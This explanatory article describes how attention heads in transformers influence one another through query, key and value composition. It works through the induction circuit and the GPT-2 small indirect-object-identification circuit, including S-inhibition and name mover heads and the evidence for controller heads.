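# How attention heads in transformers suppress and redirect one another

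## How one attention head can change where another attends

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a number, called a logit. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. The layers between input and output contain two kinds of component. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process information at one token position at a time, while attention heads move information between positions. At each token, a head takes a weighted average of information from that token and earlier ones, and it "attends" most to the tokens with the largest weights. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes this division of labour. It means that whatever a model computes from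 earlier words depends on where its heads attend.

A head's attention weights vary from text to text. The head computes them from vectors that earlier heads helped build, so an earlier head can make a later one attend more or less to a token. Heads can also oppose each other at the output, where one raises a word's logit and another lowers it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reconstruct the computations inside trained networks, have found both kinds of interaction in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads each that OpenAI released in 2019. They disagree about whether a few specialised heads control where the rest attend.

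### A running sum at every token

Most of the vocabulary for this subject comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), who in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* took apart very small transformers with no MLPs. Their starting point is the residual stream, a running vector that the model keeps at each token position. It begins as an encoding of the token (in GPT-2, plus an encoding of its position). Every head and every MLP then reads the vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. No component overwrites the vector, so at any depth it is a plain sum:

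```
x = token and position encoding
    + outputs of all earlier heads
    + outputs of all earlier MLPs
```

After the last layer the model multiplies this vector by an "unembedding" matrix to get the logits. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, writes the step out: the logit of a token is the dot product of the final vector with that token's column in the matrix. A dot product with a sum is a sum of dot products, so each head makes its own separate contribution to each logit. (GPT-2 first rescales the vector, an operation known as layer normalisation, so the contributions share a scaling factor that changes from text to text.)

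In GPT-2 small, the residual stream has 768 dimensions, but each head reads and writes through only 64. Two heads can therefore write to the same stream without affecting each other. A later head can respond to an earlier one only if the directions it reads from overlap with the directions the earlier head writes to.

Each head has four weight matrices, which work in pairs. W_Q turns the vector at the destination (the position from which the head attends) into a query, and W_K turns the vector at each possible source into a key. The dot product of query and key is the attention score. W_V turns the source vector into a value, and W_O carries the weighted average of the values back into the stream. Multiplying out each pair gives W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K and W_OV = W_O W_V, and the whole head fits in three lines, for destination d and source s:

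```
score(d, s) = x_dᵀ W_QK x_s
A(d, s)     = exp(score(d, s)) / Σ_j exp(score(d, j))
output(d)   = Σ_s A(d, s) W_OV x_s
```

Real models also divide the score by the square root of the head's dimension. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a language model, gives the formula in this form. We can fold the constant into W_QK, so it changes nothing below.

The QK circuit, W_QK, determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit, W_OV, determines what the head writes when it attends there. The two matrices are independent, so a head that attends to the name "John" might write a vector that makes "John" more likely as the next word, makes it less likely, or only records the position of "John" in the sentence.

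Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification (IOI). They label four positions in the sentence: IO is the name that occurs once (Mary), S1 and S2 are the first and second mentions of the repeated name (John), and END is the last token, where the model must produce its answer.

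### Three ways for one head's output to enter another

The vector x_d in the score is a sum, and the output of an earlier head is one of its terms. Call the earlier head 1 and the later one head 2. Write o_d for what head 1 added at position d, and r_d for everything else in the stream there. Head 2's score then splits in two:

```
score2(d, s) = r_dᵀ W_QK2 x_s  +  o_dᵀ W_QK2 x_s
```

The split is exact because the score is linear in the query. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) relies on the same property to divide attention scores among the features that produce them, and to measure how much of a score remains unexplained. Now substitute what head 1 computed, o_d = Σ_j A1(d, j) W_OV1 x_j, into the second term:

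```
query composition:  Σ_j A1(d, j) x_jᵀ W_OV1ᵀ W_QK2 x_s
```

Head 1 moves information from position j to position d. The product W_OV1ᵀ W_QK2 then determines whether that information raises or lowers head 2's score for source s. A negative contribution to the score means inhibition. For example, if d is END, j is S2 (the second mention of "John") and s is S1 (the first), a negative contribution would mean that the information head 1 moves from the second mention lowers head 2's attention to the first.

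If head 1's term adds the same amount to the score of every source, it has no effect, because the extra factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax and cancels. A signal in the query can therefore redirect attention only if it interacts with something that distinguishes one key from the others, such as the identity of the name or its place in the sentence.

Key composition is the same substitution on the other side. Head 1 now acts at the source position s, and its output becomes part of the key:

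```
key composition:  x_dᵀ W_QK2 W_OV1 Σ_j A1(s, j) x_j
```

Changing the query at d affects how head 2 attends from d to every source, while changing the key at s affects how every later position attends to s. Queries and keys can also carry different information, because each position in a GPT-style model receives information only from itself and earlier positions. The vector at S1 depends only on the words up to S1, so the key there can't encode the fact that "John" will appear again. A later head can avoid S1 because of the repetition only if its query carries that information. Similarly, Wang and colleagues focused on the queries at END because the keys of names so early in the sentence probably contain little task-specific information.

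(When head 1 writes at both positions, the product has a further term in which its output meets itself, once in the query and once in the key. With many heads the number of such terms grows quickly. GPT-2 small alone has 9,504 pairs of an earlier-layer and a later-layer head, and each pair can interact in three ways.)

The remaining way is value composition. Here head 1's output at s does not alter where head 2 attends. It alters what head 2 picks up there. Put o_s into the output formula in place of x_s:

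```
Σ_s A2(d, s) W_OV2 · Σ_j A1(s, j) W_OV1 x_j
   =  Σ_j (A2·A1)(d, j) (W_OV2·W_OV1) x_j
```

Value composition, in which head 2 reads head 1's output through its values, has the same form as a single head with attention pattern A2·A1 and matrix W_OV2·W_OV1. Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head. If both heads attend to the previous token, for example, the virtual head attends two tokens back. Query and key composition can't be reduced to a single head in this way, because they act through head 2's softmax.

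Elhage and colleagues found that virtual heads, the paths that run through two attention heads in succession, contributed little in a two-layer model, though they expected the contribution might be larger in bigger models. They measured this by removing those paths while holding every attention pattern fixed. This isolates value composition, so it does not measure how much the patterns themselves depend on earlier heads.

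Layer normalisation complicates all three derivations a little. Before passing each vector to a head, the model rescales it by a factor that depends on the whole vector. On the query side, this multiplies all scores from one position by the same factor, which makes attention sharper or flatter but does not change which token scores highest. On the key side, the factor differs from token to token, so it can change which token scores highest.

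### The induction circuit

The simplest composition of attention heads that researchers have worked out in a trained model is the induction circuit, which continues repeated text. Suppose each word is one token, and a passage contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again. A model with an induction circuit will predict "Lovelace" after the second "Ada", even if the name never appeared in its training data.

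It takes two heads. At the position of "Lovelace", a head in an early layer attends to the token just before and writes information about "Ada" into the stream. This previous-token head does the same thing at every position, whatever the words are. Later in the passage, at the second "Ada", an induction head in a higher layer forms its query from the current token. The key at "Lovelace" now contains "Ada", thanks to the earlier head, so query and key match and the induction head attends to "Lovelace". Its OV circuit copies what it finds there, and the logit of "Lovelace" goes up. In the notation above, the previous-token head has A1(s, s−1) close to 1, and the key composition term shrinks to

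```
x_dᵀ W_QK2 W_OV1 x_(s−1)
```

which is large when the token at d is the same as the token before s.

Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers, as expected if the heads depend on composition. The heads also attended to the right places in random sequences of tokens repeated several times, where ordinary word statistics are no help. If the account is correct, the weight matrix that compares query and key should favour identical tokens, and the OV matrix should map a token to itself. Both properties tend to produce positive eigenvalues, and both matrices had strongly positive eigenvalues for every induction head in the model, which strong composition alone would not have guaranteed.

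The same pairing exists in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues looked for heads that affect the answer through the induction heads' keys and found two, 4.11 (layer 4, head 11, counting from zero) and 2.2. On random tokens, these two heads attend to the previous token more strongly than any others in the model. Wang and colleagues also looked for heads that act through the induction heads' queries, but found no significant effect.

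Someone who inspected only the induction head's attention pattern would see that it attends to "Lovelace" but not why. The cause is another head, at a different position, whose own attention pattern looks trivial.

### Why attention is competitive

The softmax denominator makes the weights that a head assigns from one position add up to 1. Adding b to one token's score multiplies that token's unnormalised weight by e^b, and the softmax then rescales all the weights to sum to 1. *COMPASS* (2025), a system for reducing false statements by language models, adds such an amount to the scores of tokens in the supplied context to increase the attention they receive.

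An earlier head can do something similar from inside the model by composing with a later head's query. Suppose a head at END attends to names, and its scores are 2 for IO, 2 for S1 and 0 for the first token of the text. An earlier head then lowers the score of S1 by 2.

| Token | Score before | Weight before | Score after | Weight after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IO (Mary) | 2 | 0.47 | 2 | 0.79 |
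| S1 (John) | 2 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.11 |
| First token | 0 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.11 |

Since e² is about 7.39, the first set of weights is 7.39, 7.39 and 1, each divided by their sum, 15.78. The second set is 7.39, 1 and 1, each divided by 9.39. The last column adds up to 1.01 because of rounding. Mary's weight rose by about two thirds even though her score stayed the same.

Lowering one token's score therefore has the same effect on attention as raising every other token's score by the same amount. An earlier head that added 2 to the scores of IO (Mary) and the first token, and left S1 (John) unchanged, would produce exactly the weights in the last column. The raw scores would differ, but nothing later in the model depends on them, so such a head can be described either as inhibiting John or as promoting every other token. Raising only Mary's score by 2 has a different effect, giving scores of 4, 2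 and 0 and weights of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02.

The attention that S1 loses goes to the other tokens in proportion to the weights they already have. In the example, Mary has 7.39 times the weight of the first token both before and after the inhibition. If Mary's score had started at 0, suppressing John would have left all three tokens with a third each. Inhibition can only make a token win if it already scored higher than the other remaining tokens, so a head that finds the right name through inhibition must also have some other mechanism that makes it attend to names.

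The first token is in the example because heads often attend to it by default. Elhage and colleagues observed that induction heads attend there when there is no match, and that the value vectors at such default positions tend to be small, so the head writes almost nothing. Attention that moves away from a name may go to the first token and have no further effect.

Some newer designs build this option into the architecture. In *Step 3.5 Flash*, each head has a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output. The report shows that the gate is equivalent to an extra token that absorbs part of the attention and returns nothing. Tokens still compete for attention, but the gate can reduce the head's entire output. The model computes the gate from the same residual stream vector, so an earlier head can also affect a later one through its gate, which GPT-2 does not have.

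### Two different things called suppression

In the worked example, the earlier head suppresses John by changing what another head attends to. A head can also lower John's logit directly, without affecting any other head's attention, by writing a vector that points away from John's direction in the unembedding matrix. Papers use "suppression" and "inhibition" for both mechanisms, and the IOI circuit contains both. Its S-inhibition heads reduce later heads' attention to the repeated name, while its negative name mover heads attend to a name and lower that name's logit.

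Redirecting the name-copying head in the example raises Mary's logit and lowers John's, while a head that writes against John only lowers John's. Suppose the name-copying head adds 3 times its attention weight on each name to that name's logit. With weights of 0.47 and 0.47, it adds about 1.4 to both Mary and John, so it favors neither. Once the earlier head has redirected it, it adds about 2.4 to Mary and 0.3 to John, a gap of roughly 2. A head that writes against John could create the same gap by subtracting 2 from his logit, but Mary's logit would stay at 1.4.

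A head that works by changing another head's attention must sit in an earlier layer than that head, and removing the name-copying head also removes this route to the output. A head that directly lowers the logit for "John" can sit in any layer. If it attends to John because the model is about to predict "John", the behaviour is called copy suppression.

One head may well both lower John's logit directly and change where a later head attends. Its output is a single vector in the residual stream, available to every later component, and the part that lowers the logit need not be the part that a later query picks up. There are also intermediate cases. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that certain heads read information from the stream and write its negative back, apparently to clear space. This could change where a later head attends if that head's query or key depended on the deleted information.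 Finding out which kind of suppression a given head performs requires measuring its effect along each route separately.

### Measuring one head's effect on another

The usual metric in IOI is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name. It equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two names' probabilities, so it does not depend on how probable the other words are. Across 100,000 sentences, Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small, which corresponds to the correct name being about 35 times as probable as the repeated one. The metric does not detect the effect of a head that raises or lowers both names' logits equally.

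Ablation means replacing a component's output with something uninformative and observing what the model loses. The crudest replacement is zero, but Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average size of their usual inputs. They instead used the component's average output over sentences with the same template but three different, unrelated names. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so an average over IOI sentences would still contain that information. Averaging over sentences with three different names removes it but keeps whatever the two sets have in common, such as the grammar of the template.

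Ablating a head removes its influence on everything downstream. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, is more selective and can test whether head 1 affects the answer through head 2's query.

1. They run the model on an IOI sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and store the output of every head for both.
2. They run it again on the IOI sentence with every head's output frozen at its original value, except that head 1 gets its output from the other version. They record the query that head 2 would now compute.
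3. They run the IOI sentence a last time, insert the recorded query into head 2, let everything after it respond normally, and note how far the logit difference falls.

The second step freezes the other heads, so head 1 cannot affect head 2 through a third head. It can still affect head 2 through an MLP, because the method recomputes the MLPs. A "direct" effect in this literature may therefore include some MLP processing. Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of sentences. The same procedure works for keys, values and the final logits. With the logits as the target, it isolates the direct writing that the previous section contrasted with redirection.

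Both methods need prompts. The composition score needs only the weights. For the earlier head's OV matrix W2 and a matrix W1 of the later head, it is

```
||W1 W2|| / (||W1|| ||W2||)
```

where ||·|| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. W1 is the transpose of W_QK for query composition, W_QK itself for key composition and W_OV for value composition. The score lies between 0 and 1. The LessWrong post *formalizing composition* explains what it responds to: every matrix stretches some directions more than others, and the score is high when the directions that the earlier head amplifies most are also the ones to which the later head is most sensitive. Elhage and colleagues subtracted the score that random matrices of the same shape would get, and most pairs of heads in their two-layer model came out below that level. They later had to correct their diagram of the results, because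 a bug in their software had computed a different quantity. The link from the previous-token head to the induction heads survived. The corrected version showed more composition elsewhere, with two induction heads also drawing on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) object that a few strongly amplified directions can dominate the score, and that routine preprocessing of the weights shifts it substantially. They propose ignoring amplification and measuring only how much the two heads' 64-dimensional subspaces overlap. Across all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, the two measures largely agree, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. Among the pairs that either measure ranks in its top 3%, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19, which is a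 problem because these are the pairs people look at. The overlap measure gives a high query-side value to the link from S-inhibition head 8.10 to name mover head 9.6, which Wang and colleagues had found using prompts.

Neither measure has a sign, so a high value could equally mean attraction or inhibition. A strong link also doesn't have to matter for the task at hand. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) ranks the heads upstream of a given head by how strongly they compose with it. Starting from name mover heads in GPT-2 small, it finds an S-inhibition head upstream every time, at a median rank of 4, ahead of every other class. When the ranking includes layer 0, two heads that detect repeated tokens rank at the top almost everywhere. They also do so on sentences without a repeated name, so their rank is not evidence that the model uses them to solve IOI.

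### What a controller head would have to do

Such findings have three competing explanations. The first is that a few dedicated heads consistently set where other heads attend. The second is that attention is controlled through a handful of directions that some heads write and others read. This view draws on work such as *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025), which traces a head's attention to low-dimensional features in the tokens. The third is that many partly redundant heads each shift attention a little, and the pattern is their combined effect.

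The view that particular heads control others makes the most specific claim, and it is clear in advance what evidence would support it. Patching a controller head's output into other heads' queries or keys should change their attention weights, and the controller's effect on the answer should come through that change. A head that only lowers a word's logit directly is not a controller, however large its effect on the logit difference.

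The head also has to act selectively, lowering attention to some tokens and not others depending on what the text contains. The previous-token head in the induction circuit does not meet this condition. The induction head cannot attend to the right tokens without it, but it passes on the preceding token at every position, and the induction head's own query determines which tokens are selected.

A head's role has to persist when the input changes, and its behaviour on one template is weak evidence that it does. For example, induction heads in GPT-2 small are known for continuing repeated sequences, but Wang and colleagues found that in the indirect object identification (IOI) task, they supply the S-inhibition heads with the position of the repeated name.

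Finally, removing the head should make the model worse at directing attention. This is the hardest requirement to check by ablation. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name mover heads, which copy the answer to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. A small drop in performance after ablation can therefore mean either that a head did little or that it did a lot and other heads made up for its removal.

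## The case for dedicated controller heads

The strongest evidence that some heads control others is the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. A circuit is a set of components and connections that accounts for some behaviour of a model. This one contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, and those 26 fall into seven classes. Four of the 26, the S-inhibition heads, turn other heads' attention away from the repeated name.

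The 2022 result concerns a 2019 model far smaller than current ones, so it is better evidence of what can happen in a transformer than of what usually happens. Researchers still use it as a reference. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding circuits automatically, describes IOI as the most replicated task in the field and checks its algorithms against the head classes from 2022.

### What the circuit has to explain

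Wang and colleagues made the sentences by filling 15 templates with 100 English first names and short lists of places and objects. In each template, the repeated name can come first or second in the opening clause. It comes second in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

The mean logit difference is 3.56, and GPT-2 small gives the correct name (IO) a higher logit than the repeated name (S) in 99.3% of sentences. Both figures compare only the two names, and the mean probability of the correct name is only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) used a stricter test, which required the model to produce the correct name. The model did so on 79.7% of 300 similar prompts. Most of the failures involved one object: the model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which somebody gives "the keys", and on 19 of the other 255. The IOI circuit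 therefore explains how the model chooses between two names, which is only part of what determines the next word.

The circuit is supposed to find the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

### Working backward from the answer

Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the heads that affected the logits, then worked back toward the input, using it at each stage to find the heads that influenced those they had just found.

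The first stage looked for heads that act directly on the logits. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 caused a sharp drop in the logit difference, which means that these heads normally help. (Patching two others, 10.7 and 11.10, raised it. These are the negative name movers.)

The three helpful heads attend from END to IO with a mean weight of 0.59. Across 500 sentences, a head's attention weight on a name had a correlation above 0.81 with how far its output pointed in that name's direction in the unembedding matrix. This suggests that the heads copy names, but the correlation could be particular to IOI sentences, so Wang and colleagues also tested the OV circuits separately from the attention. They took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP, multiplied it by a head's OV matrix, and converted the result into logits, as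 if the head had attended only to that name. For each of the three heads, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

These name movers copy whichever name they attend to. If they attended to John, they would raise the logit of "John". Their OV circuits copy right and wrong names alike, so the choice of name has to come from where the heads attend.

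Wang and colleagues therefore patched paths into the name movers' queries next. Four heads stood out: 7.3 and 7.9 in layer 7, and 8.6 and 8.10 in layer 8. When all four paths were patched at once, the name movers attended more to S1 and less to IO. The patch changed only the name movers' queries, so it damaged the answer by changing their attention. A controller head should have this kind of effect, and it is why the four are called "S-inhibition" heads.

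The S-inhibition heads attend from END to S2, with a mean weight of 0.51. They do not attend to S1, the position they steer the name movers away from, so any information they pass on about S1 must already be in the residual stream at S2.

### The token signal and the position signal

An S-inhibition head could steer the name movers away from John in two ways. It could pass on the identity of the repeated name, which Wang and colleagues call the token signal, so that the name movers attend less to any "John". Or it could pass on where that name first appeared, called the position signal, so that the name movers attend less to that position whatever name is there.

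The two signals agree in an ordinary IOI sentence, so Wang and colleagues separated them by running the model on one sentence while replacing the outputs of all four S-inhibition heads with their outputs on another, the donor sentence. For "Mary and John … John", the donor "John and Mary … John" keeps the repeated name but changes where it first appears. The donor "Anna and Paul … Paul" uses random new names but keeps the positions. Combining such changes gives six cases. The names below are examples, and each figure is an average over many sentences.

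| Donor sentence | Token signal | Position signal | Logit difference, Mary minus John |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mary and John … John | original | original | 3.55 |
| Anna and Paul … Paul | random | original | 2.45 |
| John and Mary … Mary | inverted | original | 1.77 |
| John and Mary … John | original | inverted | −0.99 |
| Paul and Anna … Paul | random | inverted | −1.96 |
| Mary and John … Mary | inverted | inverted | −3.16 |

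The position signal matters more. Inverting it alone is enough to make the model prefer John, while inverting the token signal alone only halves Mary's lead. Wang and colleagues summarise the table with a sum of two effects:

```
logit difference ≈ 2.31 · p + 0.99 · t
```

Here p is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and t is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or inverted token signal. The mean error is about 7% of the baseline. The formula's predictions are too low in every row, by 0.14 to 0.45, so adding a constant of about 0.28 would improve it. Perhaps the constant reflects other heads, which still process the original sentence and slightly favour Mary.

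The last row is the best single piece of evidence for controller heads. The experiment replaced the outputs of four heads but left the sentence, the other 140 heads' weights and the name movers' ability to copy unchanged. The name movers then attended to S1 and copied it, and John became about 24 times as probable as Mary. The new outputs fed into everything downstream, so some of the effect may have reached the answer by routes other than the name movers' queries. But the two signals were enough to account for the full average difference between the name movers' attention to IO and to S1.

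Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found a similar result in a different model and task in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. When they forced three inhibition heads in GPT-2 medium to attend to wrong answers about the colours of objects, the heads that copy answers attended less to those answers.

### Where the position signal comes from

The S-inhibition heads read from S2, so Wang and colleagues next patched the paths from heads at S2 into the S-inhibition heads' values. Four heads had a clear effect. Duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from S2 to S1, the earlier occurrence of the same token. Induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend from S2 to the token just after S1, which is "went" in the running example.

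Both kinds of head attend to positions that depend on where S1 is, so they are plausible sources of the position signal. To test this, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from sentences that had a different position signal. The logit difference fell at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the S-inhibition heads. When the replacement outputs came from sentences with a different repeated name in the same positions, the fall was less than 8% as large.

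The position signal therefore comes almost entirely from upstream heads. The token signal evidently doesn't, and may come from the S2 token itself. The residual stream at S2 starts out as an encoding of the token "John", so an S-inhibition head attending there can pick up the name without help from other heads.

In 2022, Wang and colleagues guessed that the position signal encodes the distance between S1 and S2, because lengthening the start of the donor sentences made almost no difference (3.57 against 3.56). Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found a different answer in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each direction corresponds to a recognisable concept. Three such directions in the output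 of layer 5's attention heads mattered for IOI, and all three appeared to respond to repeated tokens that had earlier stood just before or after the word "and".

Kissane and colleagues tested this idea without the autoencoder by replacing the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at S2 with outputs from donor sentences. One set of donor sentences had new names, filler text at the start, and more filler between S1 and S2, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". Their outputs preserved 93% of the logit difference, measured against deleting the outputs. Outputs from another set, which changed only "and" to "alongside", preserved 43%. Since the first set changed the distance between S1 and S2, most of the signal can't encode that distance.

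This fits what the induction heads attend to. If the repeated name comes first in "Mary and John", the token after S1 is "and", and if it comes second, the token after S1 is a verb. An induction head that carries information about that token to S2 would distinguish the two orders. The finding also suggests that the position signal is less general than a pointer to an arbitrary place in the text, because it depends on the word "and". *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes the dominant part of the signal in similarly narrow terms, as a choice between the first and the second name in the opening clause.

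### One sentence from start to finish

The model computes the steps for "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" in this order.

| Layers | Computed at | Heads | Attend mainly to | Information passed on | Link from earlier heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 3 | second "John" (S2) | duplicate-token heads 0.1, 3.0 | first "John" (S1) | where John first stood | none traced |
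| 2 and 4 | "went" | previous-token heads 2.2, 4.11 | first "John" (S1) | John came just before | none traced |
| 5 and 6 | second "John" (S2) | induction heads 5.5, 6.9 | "went" | where John first stood | key composition with the previous-token heads |
| 7 and 8 | final "to" (END) | S-inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | second "John" (S2) | the name John and its first position | value composition with the duplicate-token and induction heads |
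| 9 and 10 | final "to" (END) | name movers 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "Mary" (IO) | the name Mary | query composition with the S-inhibition heads |

The induction heads find "went" in the same way as "Lovelace" in the earlier example, through what the previous-token heads added to its key.

The link from S2 to END is value composition. The duplicate-token and induction heads write their output at S2, which changes the values that the S-inhibition heads read there and move to END. A name mover at END computes its query only from the vector at END, so information held only at S2 can't affect that query until another component moves it.

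In the last step, the information enters the name movers' queries and lowers their attention scores for John relative to Mary. The softmax shifts weight to Mary, and the name movers' OV circuits raise her logit. Until the name movers attend to Mary, the heads in this chain pass along information about John, and none of them has to represent "Mary is the answer".

### How much of the behaviour the circuit reproduces

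To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated every attention head outside it and left the MLPs intact. They kept each head in the circuit only at the positions where it is supposed to act, which amounts to 1.1% of all head-position pairs.

If F(M) is the mean logit difference of the full model and F(C) that of the circuit, the faithfulness criterion asks for a small gap between them:

```
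|F(M) − F(C)| = |3.56 − 3.10| = 0.46
```

The gap is 13% of the full model's value, so the circuit reaches 87% of the model's performance.

Removing one class of heads at a time from the circuit shows roughly what each contributes. Without the S-inhibition heads, the logit difference falls from 3.10 to 0.24, the largest drop for any class in the table above. It falls to 0.60 without the duplicate-token heads, 0.97 without the induction heads and 1.31 without the previous-token heads. (The duplicate-token and induction classes also include three heads with less distinct attention patterns.) Without the three name movers, the difference is still 2.11, because the circuit includes backup heads that can also copy names.

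The S-inhibition heads are much weaker individually than as a group. The logit difference is 3.10 with all four in the circuit, but with only one left it is 1.01 for head 8.10, 0.92 for 7.9, 0.86 for 8.6 and 0.43 for 7.3. This may be why some automatic methods overlook them. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) reports that a method that uses gradients to estimate each connection's individual effect gives S-inhibition heads low scores, and drops some of them when it keeps only a small circuit. The evidence for a class of controller heads is stronger than the evidence for any single controller head.

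The 87% figure is weaker support than it looks. Wang and colleagues also built a simpler circuit from the 13 heads in the table, with no backup or negative heads, and its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's. This circuit matched the model more closely with half as many heads, so faithfulness does not determine which heads belong in the circuit. They therefore also compared circuit and model after removing the same heads from both, and the two differed greatly in the hardest of those tests.

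Another weakness of faithfulness is that it compares averages, so a circuit can match the model's mean and still disagree with it on particular sentences. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) separated the sentences on which GPT-2 small favors the right name from those on which it favors the wrong one. With the other heads replaced by averages, the 26-head circuit favored the same name as the model on about 99% of the first group but only 15.2% of the second. There are only two names to choose from, so the circuit gave the right answer on the other 84.8% of the second group, and it is therefore a poor account of how the model fails.

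The model's errors still support the link between S-inhibition heads and name movers. Zhang and colleagues searched for omitted heads that would make the circuit fail as the model does. On a fresh set of 26,000 sentences, which contained 225 errors, adding 63 head-position pairs to the circuit raised the share of errors it reproduced from 14% to 75%. Of the 137 errors recovered this way, they could reproduce 120 in the original circuit by changing only the part of the S-inhibition heads' output that comes from S2, as it enters the name movers' queries. The original circuit already included the S-inhibition heads, but their inputs were incomplete. When these heads received the missing information, the name movers attended to the wrong name.

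These 137 errors are the ones that the larger circuit could recover, so they may not be typical of all the model's mistakes. In 35 of them, changing only the name movers' keys at IO produced the wrong answer, so not all of the errors depend on queries alone. Wang and colleagues set these keys aside because they assumed that the keys carry little information about the task. That assumption appears to be roughly true of the average sentence but false of some of the sentences that the model gets wrong.

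### Sentences in which both names repeat

If the model works by discarding repeated names, it should have trouble when both names repeat. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the opening clause and "John gave a drink to", so that John and Mary each occur twice.

The mean logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model ranked John above Mary in 23.4% of cases, compared with 0.7% on the ordinary sentences. Adding a sentence did not by itself cause the change. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead of Mary, so that his name appeared three times and hers once, the logit difference was 3.64 and the model ranked John above Mary in 0.4% of cases.

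Wang and colleagues point out that someone could have come up with these sentences without knowing the circuit. Still, the circuit predicted which change would hurt the model's performance and which would not, and that is a better test than fitting the sentences they derived it from.

The result also counts against the simple three-step procedure. Discarding every repeated name would leave nothing to output, yet the model still preferred Mary about 77% of the time. The S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". The original analysis could not have anticipated this because its sentences never repeated both names. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) later found, in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, that on similar sentences head 8.6 attended about equally to both, while heads 7.3 and 7.9 attended mostly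 to the second "John". Together, these heads would suppress John more than Mary in the name movers, which would then produce the right answer more often than not.

### Whether the circuit is a hierarchy

One could describe the S-inhibition heads as sitting above the name movers in a hierarchy, since the former determine where the latter attend. But the S-inhibition heads depend on other heads in turn. The formula for query composition helps to show how much of the control is theirs. Leaving out layer normalisation, the amount that an S-inhibition head adds to a name mover's score for S1, by way of what it reads at S2, is

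```
A_inh(END, S2) · x_S2ᵀ W_OV,infᵀ W_QK,mover x_S1
```

where W_OV,inf is the S-inhibition head's OV matrix and W_QK,mover the name mover's QK matrix.

The duplicate-token and induction heads write information about where "John" first appears into the vector x_S2. Changing their position signal has at least 88% of the effect of changing the S-inhibition heads directly. If a controller is any head whose output determines where the name movers attend, these heads, which act one step earlier, qualify almost as well as the S-inhibition heads. The induction heads depend on the previous-token heads, which attend to the preceding token whatever the sentence is about.

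Whether an S-inhibition head suppresses attention to John depends on both its own OV matrix and the name mover's QK matrix. The same output vector would increase attention to John if the QK matrix had the opposite sign. Path patching measures the combined effect of the two heads, so it cannot show whether the S-inhibition heads turn the signal that John appeared earlier into a negative one or pass it on unchanged to name movers that respond negatively to it.

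The name movers also have a tendency to attend to names, which no S-inhibition head supplies. Without it, suppressing attention to John would not shift attention to Mary in particular.

A_inh(END, S2), the S-inhibition head's attention to S2, is the part of the expression that belongs most clearly to the S-inhibition head. It determines which name's information reaches END, and the sentences in which both names repeat show that this choice matters. The circuit as a whole is better described as a chain than a hierarchy. The S-inhibition heads select a position to read from and carry the result to END, where the name movers can use it. They are controllers in the sense that they set the name movers' attention, but they work with information that other heads have computed.

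### What the analysis leaves open

Wang and colleagues say they do not understand what makes the S-inhibition heads attend to S2. They found no head with a significant direct effect on these heads' queries. The queries may depend mostly on the final token, its position and the MLPs, or on many heads whose individual effects are too small to detect.

Three heads increased the logit difference through the S-inhibition heads' keys at S2. Heads 5.8 and 5.9 resemble induction heads and 0.10 resembles a duplicate-token head, but all three have more diffuse attention patterns than the heads in the table. The two main duplicate-token heads, 0.1 and 3.0, reduced the logit difference through these keys, even though they increased it through the S-inhibition heads' values.

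*InversionView* (2024), which reconstructs the inputs that would produce a given activation, suggests that head 5.9 may recognise the IOI pattern as a whole (two names, one of which repeats) and mark S2 as the place to attend to. This is a conjecture. The reconstruction model was trained on IOI sentences and mostly produced them, so its output couldn't show whether the activation distinguishes them from other text.

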